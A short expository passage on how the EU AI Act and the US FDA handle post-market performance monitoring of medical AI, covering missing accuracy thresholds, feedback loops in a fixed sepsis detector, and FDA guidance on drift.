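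The Act sets no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate. Technical standards are meant to fill in such details, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

The amended text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers to reduce feedback loops only in systems that "continue to learn" after sale. The rule does not cover a sepsis detector that stays fixed while its alerts change the diagnoses used to judge it, though the provider might still have to deal with that problem as part of monitoring.

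In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has relied more on guidance. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged makers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan how they would monitor performance after sale. In September 2025, without creating new duties, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure that performance in practice, including how to detect and respond to drift.
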